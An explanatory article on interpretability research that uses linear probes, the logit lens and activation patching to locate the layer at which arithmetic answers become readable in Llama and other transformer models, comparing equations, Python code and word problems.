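# Where in a language model's layers arithmetic becomes linearly readable, and whether the prompt format changes it

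## How a linear probe finds an answer inside a transformer

Large language models can solve simple arithmetic problems without writing out any working. Given the text "226 - 68 =", a model such as Meta's Llama 3 produces "158" in a single pass through a fixed stack of layers. Interpretability researchers, who study what goes on inside neural networks, want to know where in the stack the answer appears. They usually train a linear probe, a simple classifier that reads the answer from the model's internal state at one layer. Probes on the early layers do little better than guessing, but from some middle or late layer onwards they get most answers right.

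The same subtraction can also reach a model as a line of Python, or as a story about a baker who has 226 rolls and sells 68. A model might subtract the same way in every prompt format, or it might have learned several methods during training, each tied to a different kind of text. Comparing the layers at which the answer becomes readable in each format can help distinguish these possibilities. How much the comparison proves depends on what a probe measures, and understanding that requires knowing how a transformer works.

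### From prompt to prediction

A transformer, the design behind almost all current language models, works on tokens, which are entries in a fixed vocabulary of words, word fragments, numbers and symbols. Llama 3 splits "226 - 68 =" into four tokens: 226, the minus sign, 68 and the equals sign. *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues, 2024) uses this subtraction as its running example in studying arithmetic in four language models.

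For each token the model looks up a vector, the token's embedding. In Llama-3-8B, the version with 8 billion parameters and the one that turns up most often in this research, the vector has 4,096 entries and passes through 32 layers, according to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Meta's technical report. The model keeps one such vector per token all the way up the stack, and a layer can change it only by adding something to it. This running total is the residual stream. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, describe it as a plain sum:

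stream after layer n = embedding + output of layer 1 + output of layer 2 + … + output of layer n

Whatever an early layer writes therefore stays in the stream until some later layer cancels it.

A layer has an attention block followed by an MLP block. The attention block consists of heads, which copy information from one token's residual stream into another's. In Llama and similar models, they copy only from earlier tokens to later ones. The MLP (multi-layer perceptron, or feed-forward) block processes each token's stream separately. It runs the stream through a large set of neurons, 14,336 per layer in Llama-3-8B, and adds the result back. Each neuron activates more strongly the better the stream matches a particular pattern, and it adds its own fixed vector in proportion to its activation. Nikankin and colleagues show a neuron in layer 24 of Llama-3-8B that responds to subtractions with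 a result between 150 and 180, and whose vector raises the scores of the number tokens in that range. For 226 − 68, it raises the score of the correct answer, 158, but also the scores of 157 and 171, so the model needs many such neurons to arrive at one number.

The model makes its prediction from the equals sign, the final token of the prompt. Before the first layer, that token's stream contains only the embedding of "=", which is identical for every problem. Attention has to bring in the two numbers and the minus sign, and Nikankin and colleagues found heads in Llama-3-8B that each copy one of them to the final token. MLP blocks in the second half of the stack then contribute most to producing the answer. After the last layer, the model multiplies the stream by the unembedding matrix to get a score, or logit, for each of the 128,000 tokens in the vocabulary. A softmax function turns these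 scores into probabilities, and for this prompt 158 has the highest.

### One number, one token

Llama 3 has a separate token for every integer from 0 to 999, so 158 is a single token, which matters for all of this. *Value-Aware Numerical Representations for Transformer Language Models* (2026) lists the same scheme for the latest open GPT models, whereas the Qwen models and the early Llama models split every number into single digits. In GPT-J and Pythia, older models that Nikankin and colleagues also studied, only integers up to about 520 have single tokens. *IGC* (2025), a paper on adding a calculator to a language model, reports that Llama 3.1 8B splits longer numbers into groups of three digits from the left, so 1234 becomes 123 and 4.

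If a model writes 158 digit by digit, it needs only the "1" at the equals sign and can work out the 5 and the 8 in later passes. A probe for the whole answer at the equals sign would therefore be looking for something the model doesn't need to have computed yet. When the answer is one token, the model must finish the entire calculation in one pass, at the final token of the prompt. The possible answers also form a short closed list, which suits a classifier. Prompts of very different lengths can be compared at their final tokens, because the answer always comes immediately afterward. Naganna, Sijan and Kalita (2026), in *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?*, compared equations, Python code and word problems, and chose three Llama models because of how they tokenize numbers.

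This choice requires operands and results to be small, which limits multiplication most. Naganna and colleagues had only 2,520 valid multiplication problems, compared with at least 20,000 correctly answered prompts for each of the other operators. Nikankin and colleagues add that the written arithmetic children learn depends on separating a number into digits. A model with single-digit tokens may calculate differently, so findings from Llama 3 may not apply to it.

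### The probe and its score

Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, introduced the method for networks that classify images, and compared their probes to thermometers placed at many points in the network. The researcher leaves the model itself unchanged, runs prompts through it, and records the residual stream h at one layer and one token. The probe turns h into a probability for every possible answer:

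p = softmax(Wh + b)

W is a matrix with one row per possible answer, and b holds one number per answer. The score of 158 is the dot product of its row with h, plus its entry in b. The softmax raises *e* to the power of each score and divides by the total, so the results add up to 1. The probe's reading is the answer with the highest probability. Training adjusts only W and b, raising the probability of the correct answer by minimising the cross-entropy loss. Alain and Bengio point out that this is a convex problem, so training cannot get stuck in a poor local solution.

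For equations in Llama-3-8B, Naganna and colleagues had 9,399 prompts with 990 different answers. They trained the probe on 80% of the prompts (about 7,500) and tested it on the other 20% (about 1,900). The probe's matrix has roughly four million weights (990 rows of 4,096 entries), enough that it could memorise the training prompts, so only accuracy on the test prompts counts as evidence. The test equations are new to the probe, but it has usually been trained on others with the same answers. For example, a probe trained on 100 + 58 and 79 × 2 must also output 158 for 226 − 68.

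A random guess among 990 answers is right about 0.1% of the time, so an accuracy of 50% is about 500 times better than chance. If some answers are more common than others, a probe that always gives the most common one will do slightly better than chance. *Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021), a review of the method, lists this majority baseline among the usual comparisons, along with control tasks, in which the probe has to learn random labels.

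Naganna et al. and Nikankin et al. both kept only prompts that the model answers correctly. A probe trained to predict the correct answer therefore also predicts the model's own answer, and the accuracy curves describe only successful calculations. Nikankin et al. trained a separate probe for each layer at each token, or 128 probes for a four-token prompt in a 32-layer model.

The prompt's four tokens determine the answer, so no layer can add information about it. Deeper layers instead put the existing information into a form that a simple classifier, such as a linear probe, can use. Alain and Bengio compare two versions of a photograph of a lion, one shown as a page of computer code and the other as a picture. The code holds at least as much information, but only the picture would help someone who needs to flee. At the final token of a sum, attention must first bring in the operands. A probe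 may fail there because the operands have not yet arrived, or because the MLP blocks have not yet combined them or have computed only the rough size of the result.

Some studies use a regression probe, which outputs a number instead of picking from a list as a classifier does. In *LLMs Know More About Numbers than They Can Say* (2026), the formula is y = Hw + b, where H contains one recorded vector per row and w is a single direction. The training target is the base-2 logarithm of the number, so an error of 1 means being wrong by a factor of two. Such a probe can come close without being exactly right, so it is better suited to estimating magnitude than to identifying digits. In *Probing for Arithmetic Errors in Language Models* (2025), a linear regression probe was used to predict the first digit of the output of Gemma 2B IT, a small Google model, on three-digit additions. Its accuracy stayed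 low in every layer, while a logistic classifier on the same vectors improved steadily with depth. This is probably because the model arranges the digits around a circle. No single direction puts the digits on a circle in order from 0 to 9, but a classifier can give each digit its own direction. A probe can therefore fail because of its form, even where the information is present.

### Other ways of looking inside

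The logit lens, which needs no training, multiplies the residual stream at an intermediate layer by the model's own unembedding matrix, as though that layer were the last. The result is a ranking of the whole vocabulary. *PatchLens* (2026), a paper on explaining such tools to non-experts, cautions that later layers may overwrite the top-ranked token, and that information the model depends on may never appear as a top-ranked token. *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (2023) found that the lens works badly on some models, where it is biased towards certain tokens until the very end of the network, and proposed a trained correction. The lens also tends to detect an answer later than a probe does. *Addition in Four Movements* (Yan, 2025) found that probes on Llama-3-8B-Instruct read sums almost perfectly from layer 19, while the correct token first reached the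 top of the logit lens ranking somewhere between layers 23 and 31. Part of that gap arises because Yan's probe only had to choose among ten sums, while the lens has to rank the answer above every other token in the vocabulary.

Activation patching changes the model's calculation, whereas probes and the logit lens only observe it. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, explain the method with three runs: one on "The Eiffel Tower is in", one on "The Colosseum is in", and a repeat of the second in which one component gets its activation from the first. If the model now answers "Paris", that component matters for the answer. For arithmetic, Nikankin and colleagues ran "226 - 68 =" with one component's activation taken from "21 + 17 =", and measured how much probability moved from 158 to 38. The measured effect can depend on how the prompt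 is corrupted. In a test of factual recall in GPT-2 XL, Zhang and Nanda found peak effects two to five times as high when they used random noise as when they swapped in a similar word.

Mean ablation replaces a component's activation with its average over many prompts, which removes what the component contributes to the particular prompt. An average over thousands of sums may still favour number tokens in general, but it carries nothing specific to 226 or 68. A blunter method sets the activation to zero, a value that *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) calls arbitrary because there is no reason to expect zero to be neutral for a component. *Extracting Interpretable Task-Specific Circuits from Large Language Models for Faster Inference* (2024) explains that a sudden zero can also push later layers outside the range in which they normally work, since they take their input from the same stream.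 This risk is much smaller with an average. To handle prompts of different lengths, Naganna and colleagues counted positions backwards from the final token before averaging, so that the equals signs line up across equations.

### The onset layer

A probe at every layer gives a curve of accuracy against depth. To compare curves, researchers often reduce each one to its onset layer, the first layer at which test accuracy passes a stated threshold. Naganna and colleagues set the threshold at 50%. The following invented figures show how much the onset layer depends on the threshold.

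| Layer | Format A | Format B |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 5% | 5% |
| 17 | 20% | 10% |
| 18 | 45% | 30% |
| 19 | 62% | 55% |
| 20 | 85% | 90% |

At a threshold of 50%, both formats have their onset at layer 19. In the same model, a threshold of 40% moves format A's onset to layer 18 and leaves format B's at 19, while a threshold of 60% leaves A's at 19 and moves B's to 20. The two formats share layer 19 as their onset only for thresholds from 45% to just under 55%. An onset layer is a whole number, so it doesn't show differences between curves that cross the threshold within the same layer. The 15-point gap between A and B at layer 18 would be a real difference with a test set the size of Naganna and colleagues', where the standard error of an accuracy near 50% is a little over one point. The threshold matters less when the curves are steeper, because a curve that rises from 10% to 90% in one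 layer has the same onset at any threshold in between.

Thresholds also mean different things for different probes. Yan treated information as clearly present once accuracy was at or near 100%, for a probe that chose among ten neighbouring sums, such as 500 to 509, and would be right 10% of the time by chance. Naganna and colleagues used a 50% threshold, but their probe had a harder task because it chose among nearly a thousand options.

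Models have different numbers of layers, so comparisons between them often use relative depth, which is the layer number divided by the total number of layers. Layer 20 of 32 in Llama-3-8B and layer 50 of 80 in Llama-3-70B both have a relative depth of 0.625.

Papers also number layers differently, some from 0 and others from 1. Nikankin and colleagues write of layers "[16, 32]" in Llama-3-8B. They count 3,200 neurons at 200 per layer, so they mean the sixteen layers numbered 16 to 31, and their layer 16 is the seventeenth in the stack. Yan's formula numbers the embedding 0 and the first layer 1. *Linguistic Minimal Pairs Elicit Linguistic Similarity in Large Language Models* (2024) lists Llama-3-8B with 33 layers where Meta's report has 32, most likely because it counts the embedding as a layer. Two papers that both name layer 19 may therefore mean layers one apart, a difference of about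 3% of the depth of a 32-layer model. This does not affect comparisons between prompt formats within a single paper, provided the layers were counted the same way for every format.

### Same layer, same computation?

In one study, Naganna and colleagues found that equations, code and word problems had the same onset layer in each of three Llama models. This doesn't show that the formats share a computation. The model may turn every format into the same internal sum and solve that. But the researchers trained a separate probe for each format, each with its own matrix W, so the answer could lie along different directions in the stream for an equation and a word problem. Different neurons in the same layers could also have written it there. If the neurons that produce numbers all sit in the later layers, any calculation would finish at about the same depth, whatever route it took. Telling these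 cases apart takes experiments that compare the formats directly, by trying one format's probe on another, comparing the neurons that matter in each, or moving activations from a word problem into an equation.

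## Bare equations: the onset layer in models given only the sum

Nikankin and colleagues worked only with bare equations, and Naganna and colleagues extended their design to code and word problems. Nikankin and colleagues gave four models prompts such as "226 - 68 =" without solved examples, because examples would have brought in parts of the network unrelated to arithmetic. Both numbers ranged from 0 to 300, and division ignored the remainder, so the correct answer to 45 ÷ 4 was 11. They dropped every equation whose answer took more than one token, which left the probes with 1,000 possible answers for the two Llama models and 520 for Pythia-6.9B and GPT-J.

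### An onset about halfway up the stack

In all four models, the probes could read the answer with high accuracy only at the equals sign. When a model processes "68" in "226 − 68 =", attention already gives it access to 226 and the minus sign, so it could compute 158 at the second operand, one token before the equals sign. If it does, it doesn't store the result in a form that a linear probe can read accurately.

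At the equals sign, the probes fail in the early layers and start to succeed near the middle of the network:

| Model | Layers | Onset layer | Relative depth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama3-8B | 32 | 16 | 0.50 |
| Llama3-70B | 80 | 39 | 0.49 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 32 | 14 | 0.44 |
| GPT-J | 28 | 17 | 0.61 |

Llama3-70B has two and a half times as many layers as Llama3-8B, yet its onset comes at almost the same relative depth. If both models needed the same number of layers to prepare the calculation, both onsets would be near layer 16. Two models from one family are weak evidence for a general rule, and GPT-J's onset is clearly later. Nikankin and colleagues call the accuracy high without giving a cut-off, so a difference of one or two layers between models may only reflect how they read the curves.

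The figures for Pythia and GPT-J need more caution, because both models are poor at arithmetic. Pythia gets 30% of the additions and 4% of the subtractions right, and GPT-J 23% and 9%. They do better on division (75% and 64%), but half of the division problems have the answer 0, because the first number is smaller than the second. The probes used only equations that the model answered correctly. If Nikankin and colleagues pooled the four operators, as their description suggests, these accuracies imply that divisions made up about 70% of the equations for each of these two models. Equations with the answer 0 could make up about half of the total, so a probe that always predicted 0 could be right about half the time. For Llama3-8B, which gets 95% of the equations right, zero answers make up only about a fifth.

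### The neurons above the onset layer

In Llama3-8B, the answer becomes readable as soon as both numbers have been copied to the equals sign. The attention head in layer 15 copies the second number there, and the head in layer 16 copies the first. *Modular Arithmetic* (Baeumel, Gurgurov and colleagues, 2025) traced when the numbers arrive in the same model and found the same two layers. The onset therefore depends at least as much on when attention copies the numbers as on how long the model takes to combine them.

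Above layer 16, activation patching identified no important attention heads for addition or subtraction, one for division and five for multiplication. Nikankin and colleagues concluded that the MLP blocks in these layers write the answer. They then patched the neurons in these blocks one at a time and found that very few had a large effect. When they kept only the 200 most important neurons in each layer for each operator, about 1.5% of the total, and mean-ablated the others, the model could still do the arithmetic.

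They measured this with a faithfulness score:

F = (NL(part) − NL(nothing)) / (NL(model) − NL(nothing))

NL is the logit of the correct answer divided by the highest logit in the vocabulary, so it equals 1 when the correct answer ranks first. "Part" means that everything outside the selected components is mean-ablated, and "nothing" means that every component is mean-ablated. With the important heads and complete MLP blocks, F averaged 0.96 over the four operators. F is a ratio of logits, so this doesn't mean that the reduced model gets 96% of the answers right. A correct answer with 96% of the top logit still ranks below another token.

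Most of the selected neurons seem to follow simple rules, and Nikankin and colleagues call the collection a "bag of heuristics". In subtraction, for example, neuron 1647 of layer 29 responds to results divisible by 8, and its output vector favours tokens such as 192, 384 and 288. The result of 260 − 92 is 168, which is a multiple of 8 and also falls in the 150 to 180 range that activates the layer-24 neuron described earlier. Only four numbers satisfy both rules (152, 160, 168 and 176), and a few more rules of this kind would leave only one. Other neurons respond to one operand, such as a number that leaves a remainder of 2 when divided by 5. Their output vectors often don't favour any plausible answer, and these neurons probably supply information to neurons in later layers.

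To assign a rule to a neuron, Nikankin and colleagues compared all *k* equations that fit the rule with the *k* equations on which the neuron was most active. For neurons that promote answers directly, they also considered how strongly the neuron's vector favoured the correct answer. An overlap of 60% counted as a match, and 91% of the selected neurons matched at least one rule. This threshold is stricter for narrow rules than for broad ones. For example, half of all equations have an even first number, so a neuron with random activations would already overlap with that rule by about 50%.

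The knockout experiments are better evidence because they test whether the rules predict which equations will be affected. Setting all the neurons of one rule to zero lowered accuracy on equations that fit the rule by an average of 29 percentage points, from 95%. Accuracy fell less on equations that didn't fit it. Most answers survived, as one would expect if many rules support each answer. In a second test, the researchers removed only the neurons whose rules applied to a particular equation. This did far more damage than removing the same number of important neurons with unrelated rules.

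On this account, each MLP block from layer 16 on adds some support for the right number and its neighbours, so no single layer calculates the answer. The onset layer is then the first layer where a probe can tell the right number from its neighbours.

In the same layers of Llama 3 8B, Baeumel and colleagues found neurons whose activations depended on the digits in one column, and they swapped those activations between two additions. In their example, the model is given 347 + 231, which is 578, but its units neurons take their activations from 261 + 512, which is 773. The model then answers 573. Across 200 pairs of additions, swapping the units produced exactly the intended number 51% of the time, swapping the tens 33% and swapping the hundreds 68.5%. None of these additions involved a carry, which makes the columns easier to separate. The swaps covered layers 15 or 16 to 24, and extending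 them to layer 28 made little difference.

The two accounts are compatible, because a neuron that responds to results ending in 5 can be described both as following a heuristic and as part of the units circuit. They differ more in how many neurons they involve. Baeumel and colleagues selected neurons that were sensitive to a digit, so their circuits included about 60% of the neurons in each layer. Nikankin and colleagues instead selected neurons for their effect on the answer.

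### Carries, sums and digits

The onset also depends on the quantity being probed. Yan probed for several quantities in Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a version of the same model that Meta trained further to follow instructions. The prompts had the form "Calculate: 226 + 68 = ", and the probes read the last token, the space after the equals sign.

| Quantity | Options | Problems | Layers at which it becomes readable |
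|---|---|---|---|
| Order of the two numbers (larger first, smaller first or equal) | 3 | about 10,000 | early layers, with a peak near 10 |
| Carry in one column | 2 | 1,000 per column | rises from 14, near 100% by 19 |
| Sum within a block of ten, such as 500–509 | 10 | 4,000 per block | rises sharply at 16, near 100% from 19 |
| One digit of any three-digit sum | 10 | 1,000 | rises from the middle layers, levels off after 28 |

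The sharp rise in the sum probe at layer 16 agrees well with Nikankin and colleagues' onset, allowing for a difference of one in how the two papers number layers. The first row shows that some information about the operands reaches the final token well before layer 15, at least in this version of the model and with this prompt. That information is enough to tell which operand is larger, but not to give their sum.

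In the last two rows, the whole sum is readable at layer 19 but its digits only at layer 28, though the digits should be readable wherever the sum is. Yan interprets the delay as a separate stage, in which the model turns a finished result into individual digits. The gap is weak evidence for such a stage. The sums from 500 to 509 differ only in their last digit, so the sum probe was already decoding a units digit at layer 19. It also had about 3,200 training problems for one block of ten sums, while each digit probe had about 800 for all three-digit sums. With 4,096 entries in every vector, 800 examples are few, and a digit probe trained on more data might well succeed earlier.

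Yan's narrow blocks (500–509, 600–609 and so on up to 900–909) all test the units digit, so their five curves are close to five repeats of one experiment. The curves all rise at the same layers, but this is only limited evidence that larger sums become readable no later than smaller ones.

Probe accuracy for carries begins to rise about two layers before accuracy for sums rises sharply. The probes can't show that the model works out the carries and then uses them to complete the sum, as children do on paper, because the units digit of a sum doesn't depend on any carry. A carry probe also has an easier task. It chooses between two options, and a rough estimate is often enough to detect a carry out of the hundreds column, which means only that the sum is at least 1,000. Yan acknowledges that showing the model uses the carries would require interventions.

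*How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (2026) examines a model that writes out its working before it answers. At the final token of the prompt, linear probes recovered the carries well but couldn't reliably recover the result digit. The model hasn't started writing its working at that point, so the digit isn't needed yet.

With a loose enough criterion, most quantities become readable early. Kumar, Prasad and colleagues (2026), in *Linear Probes to Bayesian Manifolds*, tested 108 quantities at the equals sign in GPT-J, Llama 3.1 8B and Pythia-6.9B, including operand digits, carries and whether a number is even. They counted a quantity as decodable if the average activations for its different values were further apart than chance would explain, and didn't require a probe to get new problems right. Across all models, layers and quantities, 89% of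 combinations passed. They sampled five layers in each model, including layers 4 and 8. Even if every quantity passed at the three deeper layers, the pass rate across these two must have been nearly three quarters. By this standard, most quantities would have an onset at or before layer 8, in the same kinds of model where Nikankin and colleagues could not read the answer until layers 14 to 17.

### The lag between the probe and the logit lens

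Wen, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *The Shape of Addition*, compared probes with the logit lens in Qwen3-4B, a 36-layer model that splits numbers into single digits. The model was asked to add three ten-digit numbers and write the sum one digit at a time, while probes predicted the next digit from its activations. Probe accuracy was no better than chance up to layer 23, jumped above 80% at about layer 24, and soon passed 90%. The logit lens revealed almost nothing until about layer 30, then caught up quickly. The same pattern appeared with four numbers.

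In relative depth, the probe's onset is at 0.67 and the lens's at 0.83. The jump at layer 24 is so steep that the choice of threshold hardly changes the onset. The lag between probe and lens was similar or longer in Yan's experiment, where the most common layer for the logit lens to first rank the correct sum at the top was layer 30, at 45% of the problems.

A trained probe can find the digit along any direction in the residual stream, but the logit lens succeeds only if the digit already lies along the directions that the model's output matrix uses. The logit lens also rescales the stream with the last layer's normalisation before applying the output matrix. *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (2026) notes that this normalisation doesn't match the state of the stream at earlier layers. The tuned lens reduces such mismatches with a separate learned transformation for each layer, as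 *Why Linear Interpretability Works* (2026) explains.

Wen and colleagues conclude that the model holds the digit in an internal form from layer 24 to layer 29, and that the last layers convert it into a form the output matrix can read. The lag fits this explanation well. As with Yan's probes, though, part of the lag may arise only because the lens has far more options to rank. Restricting the lens to the ten digit tokens would show how much.

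If a linear probe can read the digit at layer 24, the model has probably finished most of the calculation by then. A logit lens alone would have placed that point six layers too late. Wen and colleagues call layers 24 to 29 the "latent computation phase", but the lag doesn't show that the model is still calculating there.

They also looked for the parts of the calculation, using small neural networks as probes in place of linear ones. Each digit of a sum depends on the sum of its own column, r, and the carry from the right, c:

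digit = (r + c) mod 10

The column sum r, the carry c and the digit itself all became clearly readable at layer 24. The carry's readability had fluctuated in earlier layers, but the column sum and carry did not clearly become readable before the digit.

The model's mistakes suggest why. Wen and colleagues define a carry potential, Φ, as the sum of everything to the right of a column, measured in units of that column. In 123 + 392 + 136, the tens column sums to 14 and the units column to 11, so the hundreds column has a potential of 1.4 + 0.11 = 1.51. Rounding down gives the true carry, 1, so the hundreds digit is 1 + 3 + 1 + 1 = 6. If the model only estimated Φ, small errors would be harmless at 1.51 but would often give the wrong carry at 1.98 or 2.01. Error rates did rise sharply near whole numbers and were lowest halfway between them, and the curve matched what an estimate with a typical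 error of about 0.05 would produce. In one sample, 93% of the wrong digits were off by exactly one.

A model that estimates the carry this way does not need to work through the columns from right to left, so the carry and the digit can appear at the same depth. Wen and colleagues also changed the digit by pushing the model's state at the final layer along the direction that separates a lower carry from a higher one. This shows that the output depends on that direction at the final layer, but it does not show what happens at layer 24.

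### A difference that is readable by layer 7

In the experiments so far, the probes read the token just before the answer. In *Mechanistic Interpretability of Structure-Aware Numerical Reasoning in LLaMA 3.1-8B*, Chowdhury, Liu and colleagues (2026) looked at an earlier token. They gave Llama 3.1 8B sequences of 29 numbers in which the steps between neighbours eventually repeat, and had it predict the next number. One sequence contains 411, 417, 409 early on and ends with 444, 450. The last step, +6, repeats the step from 411 to 417, so the next step should be −8, as it was from 417 to 409, which gives 442. The model's predictions were off by about 4 on average.

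To get this right, the model has to find the earlier step of −8 and add it to 450. Chowdhury and colleagues trained regression probes to read that step at the token 409, where it first occurs. The step became readable after about layer 7, where the probes explained more than 80% of its variation (an R² above 0.8). Because the steps ranged from −9 to 9, an R² of 0.8 corresponds to a typical error of about 2.5. That is a good estimate, but a much weaker result than identifying the exact answer among a thousand possibilities.

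Activation patching suggested that the model uses this information at a later layer. Chowdhury and colleagues ran the model on a sequence in which every number was 100, and replaced its activations at one earlier token with those from a real sequence. They also transplanted the final token's query, the vector that determines which earlier tokens its attention heads attend to. When they transplanted the token that held the step of −8, the model began to favour 92. The effect was strong only when the transplant started at layer 14 or later, so they infer that the final token fetches the step from about layer 15. Transplants that started earlier also covered those later layers but had less effect. They attribute this to interference between the two sequences, so layer 15 is an estimate.

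The eight layers between 7 and 15 therefore mostly reflect a delay before the step, already available at one token, reaches the final token. It arrives at about the depth at which attention moves the operands of a bare equation in Llama3-8B. A probe at the last number, which comes late in the sequence, couldn't decode the step at any layer. The onset near layer 16 at the equals sign thus doesn't show that a Llama model needs sixteen layers to do arithmetic, and it may need far fewer when both numbers are already available.

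The result doesn't prove that the model subtracts by layer 7, either. A difference is a linear function of two numbers, so if the residual stream at 409 holds both 417 and 409, each along its own direction, a regression probe can compute the difference itself by giving one a positive weight and the other a negative weight. The patching shows that this token carries the information the model needs to produce 92, but not what form that information takes.

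Chen, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *States Hidden in Hidden States*, found something similar in longer sums. In 13 + 24 + 41, a model could store 37 at the second plus sign and add 41 to it later. They probed the 80-layer Qwen-72B at the plus signs and the equals sign, using probes that chose among ten possible sums. Accuracy peaked near layer 10, fell almost to nothing and rose again in later layers. The early and later peaks were 92% and 100% at the second plus sign, and 75% and 37% at the equals sign. Most of these probes had a hidden layer, so they could do more of the calculation themselves than a linear probe can.

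Chen and colleagues then added an instruction before the sum telling the model to ignore the formula and answer "apple". Accuracy in the later layers dropped considerably, but the peak near layer 10 did not change. An onset measured there would be the same whether or not the model was going to answer with the sum.

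## Equations, code and word problems: the same onset layer in three Llama models

A bare equation always has its two numbers in the same places and ends with an equals sign, so a model could have learned a method that works only with this layout. Language models often solve a problem in one wording and fail on it in another. Naganna and colleagues wanted to know whether different formats use different circuits (groups of attention heads and neurons that do a job together) or the same circuit in different states. They gave three Llama models calculations posed as equations, Python code and word problems, and probed every layer for the answer.

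### Nine sets of prompts

The prompts below illustrate the formats, but their wording is invented.

| Format | Illustrative prompt | Next token |
|---|---|---|
| Equation | 226 - 68 = | 158 |
| Python code | print(226 - 68) # output: | 158 |
| Word problem | A baker has 226 rolls and sells 68. The number of rolls left is | 158 |

Each prompt stops just before its one-token answer. The probe reads at the final token, which is an equals sign in the first example, a colon in the second and the word "is" in the third. The distance from the numbers to that token also varies between formats. In the word problem, the model must also infer subtraction from "sells". Division ignores the remainder, as in the bare-equation experiment.

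The models were Llama-3-8B (32 layers), Llama-3.2-3B (28 layers) and Llama-3.2-1B (16 layers). All three are base models, which Meta trained to continue text but not to follow instructions. The prompts contained no solved examples.

Naganna and colleagues trained separate probes for each of the nine combinations of three models and three prompt formats, with one probe for every layer and token position. The training data for each probe included all four operators.

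Each set contained between 8,028 and 9,943 prompts, all of which the model had answered correctly. These totals match, to within a few prompts, a mixture of 2,500 additions, 2,500 subtractions, 2,500 divisions and every multiplication the model got right. For equations in the 8B model, adding the 1,899 correct multiplications to the other 7,500 prompts gives 9,399. If the researchers built the sets this way, the share of multiplications ranged from 7% for equations in the 1B model to 25% for code in the 8B model.

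### One onset, unequal accuracy

Naganna and colleagues report the following results at the final token, with the onset at their threshold of 50%.

| Model | Format | Prompts | Different answers | Onset layer | Peak accuracy | Peak layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | Equation | 9,399 | 990 | 19 | 92.4% | 29 |
| Llama-3-8B | Code | 9,943 | 995 | 19 | 96.7% | 29 |
| Llama-3-8B | Word problem | 9,144 | 994 | 19 | 93.3% | 29 |
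| Llama-3.2-3B | Equation | 9,139 | 988 | 18 | 89.1% | 26 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | Code | 9,775 | 995 | 18 | 96.4% | 27 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | Word problem | 8,736 | 994 | 18 | 90.0% | 26 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | Equation | 8,028 | 931 | 14 | 73.3% | 15 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | Code | 9,346 | 992 | 14 | 78.4% | 15 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | Word problem | 8,712 | 979 | 14 | 69.5% | 15 |

The layer numbers apparently start at 0, so layer 15 is the last layer of the 1B model. As a fraction of each model's depth, the onsets are at 0.59 for the 8B model, 0.64 for the 3B model and 0.88 for the 1B model.

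The curves for the three formats pass 50% at the same layer, but the formats are no longer equally readable by the upper layers. Code has the highest peak in every model, and in the 8B model it leads equations by 4.3 percentage points. With about 1,900 test prompts in each set, the standard error of that difference is less than one point. The code probe had about 6% more training data, which seems too little to explain the whole lead.

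The models' own accuracy differs far more between formats, at least for multiplication, the only operator for which the paper gives percentages. The models attempted the same number of products, 2,520, in each format:

| Model | Equations | Code | Word problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 75.4% | 96.9% | 65.3% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 65.0% | 90.3% | 49.0% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 21.0% | 73.3% | 48.2% |

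The 1B model solves three and a half times as many products in code as in equations. It also does better on word problems than on equations, while the larger models do worse on them. Format therefore affects how often the models answer correctly, but it doesn't change the onset layer. One possible reason is that the formats differ in how reliably the model extracts the numbers and the operator, but once it has them, it always finishes the calculation at the same depth. Several features of the experiment could also have made the onsets agree.

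### Differences smaller than a layer, and products the curve can miss

Equal onset layers can hide differences of less than one layer. The paper plots the full curves but gives numbers only for the onset and the peak, and it uses a single threshold.

*How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?* (2025) takes a more informative approach to a similar problem. It uses the tuned lens, the trained version of the logit lens, to follow the token that a model finally predicts. To show how the prediction develops, it records the layer after which the token stays above each of several rank thresholds for good. Onsets at 10%, 25%, 75% and 90% would give a similar profile for the arithmetic probes. If the three formats agreed at all of these thresholds, their curves would have nearly the same shape, which is a much stronger result than one shared crossing.

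The 50% threshold also represents a different share of peak accuracy from curve to curve. It is about half of the peak for code in the 8B model, but 72% of the peak for word problems in the 1B model, where probe accuracy peaks at 69.5%. A lower peak tends to make a curve cross 50% at a later layer, so part of the 1B model's late onset may come from its weaker probes.

Agreement between formats in the 1B model is also weaker evidence because its probes don't pass 50% until layer 14, leaving only layer 15. A format that lagged by one layer would have had its onset at layer 15, and one that lagged by two would never have reached the threshold. The 8B model has twelve layers after its onset, so a delay of several layers would have been clearly visible. The evidence for a shared onset layer therefore comes mainly from the 8B and 3B models.

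The paper reports only curves that pool the four operators, so the shared onset could come entirely from sums, differences and quotients. Products could become readable several layers later, and at different layers in different formats. Multiplications make up about 20% of the equations for the 8B model, so a probe that read no products at layer 19 would still reach 50% overall if it read 63% of the other results. The corresponding figure is 66% for code and 61% for word problems. Multiplication is also the operator for which the models' accuracy is known to depend heavily on format. Separate curves for each operator would show whether products become readable later.

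### About seven training examples per answer

Each set averages between 8.6 and 10 prompts per answer, and the probe trains on 80% of them, or about seven or eight per answer. Some answers must have fewer, because divisions tend to have small results. Naganna and colleagues sampled for variety when they drew a smaller set for their neuron experiments, but 200 correctly answered divisions still covered only about 96 different answers in equations and about 164 in each of the other formats.

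Seven examples are few for a probe that has to find a direction among 4,096 dimensions. The table itself contains evidence that the probes fell short. Every prompt in it is one that the model answered correctly, so after the last layer the model's own output step ranks the right token first every time. That step is almost a linear probe. Llama models first normalise the stream h by dividing it by its overall size r, a positive number, and multiplying each entry by a fixed weight from a list g. They then apply the unembedding matrix U:

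scores = U · diag(g) · h / r

Dividing all the scores by the same r doesn't change their order. A linear probe with the matrix U · diag(g), restricted to the number tokens, would therefore read every answer correctly at the last layer. The trained probes could in principle have found this matrix or an equally good one, but in the 1B model they reached only 70% to 78% at any layer. Since the information was there in linear form, the missing 22 to 30 points at the last layer reflect what the probes failed to learn from their examples.

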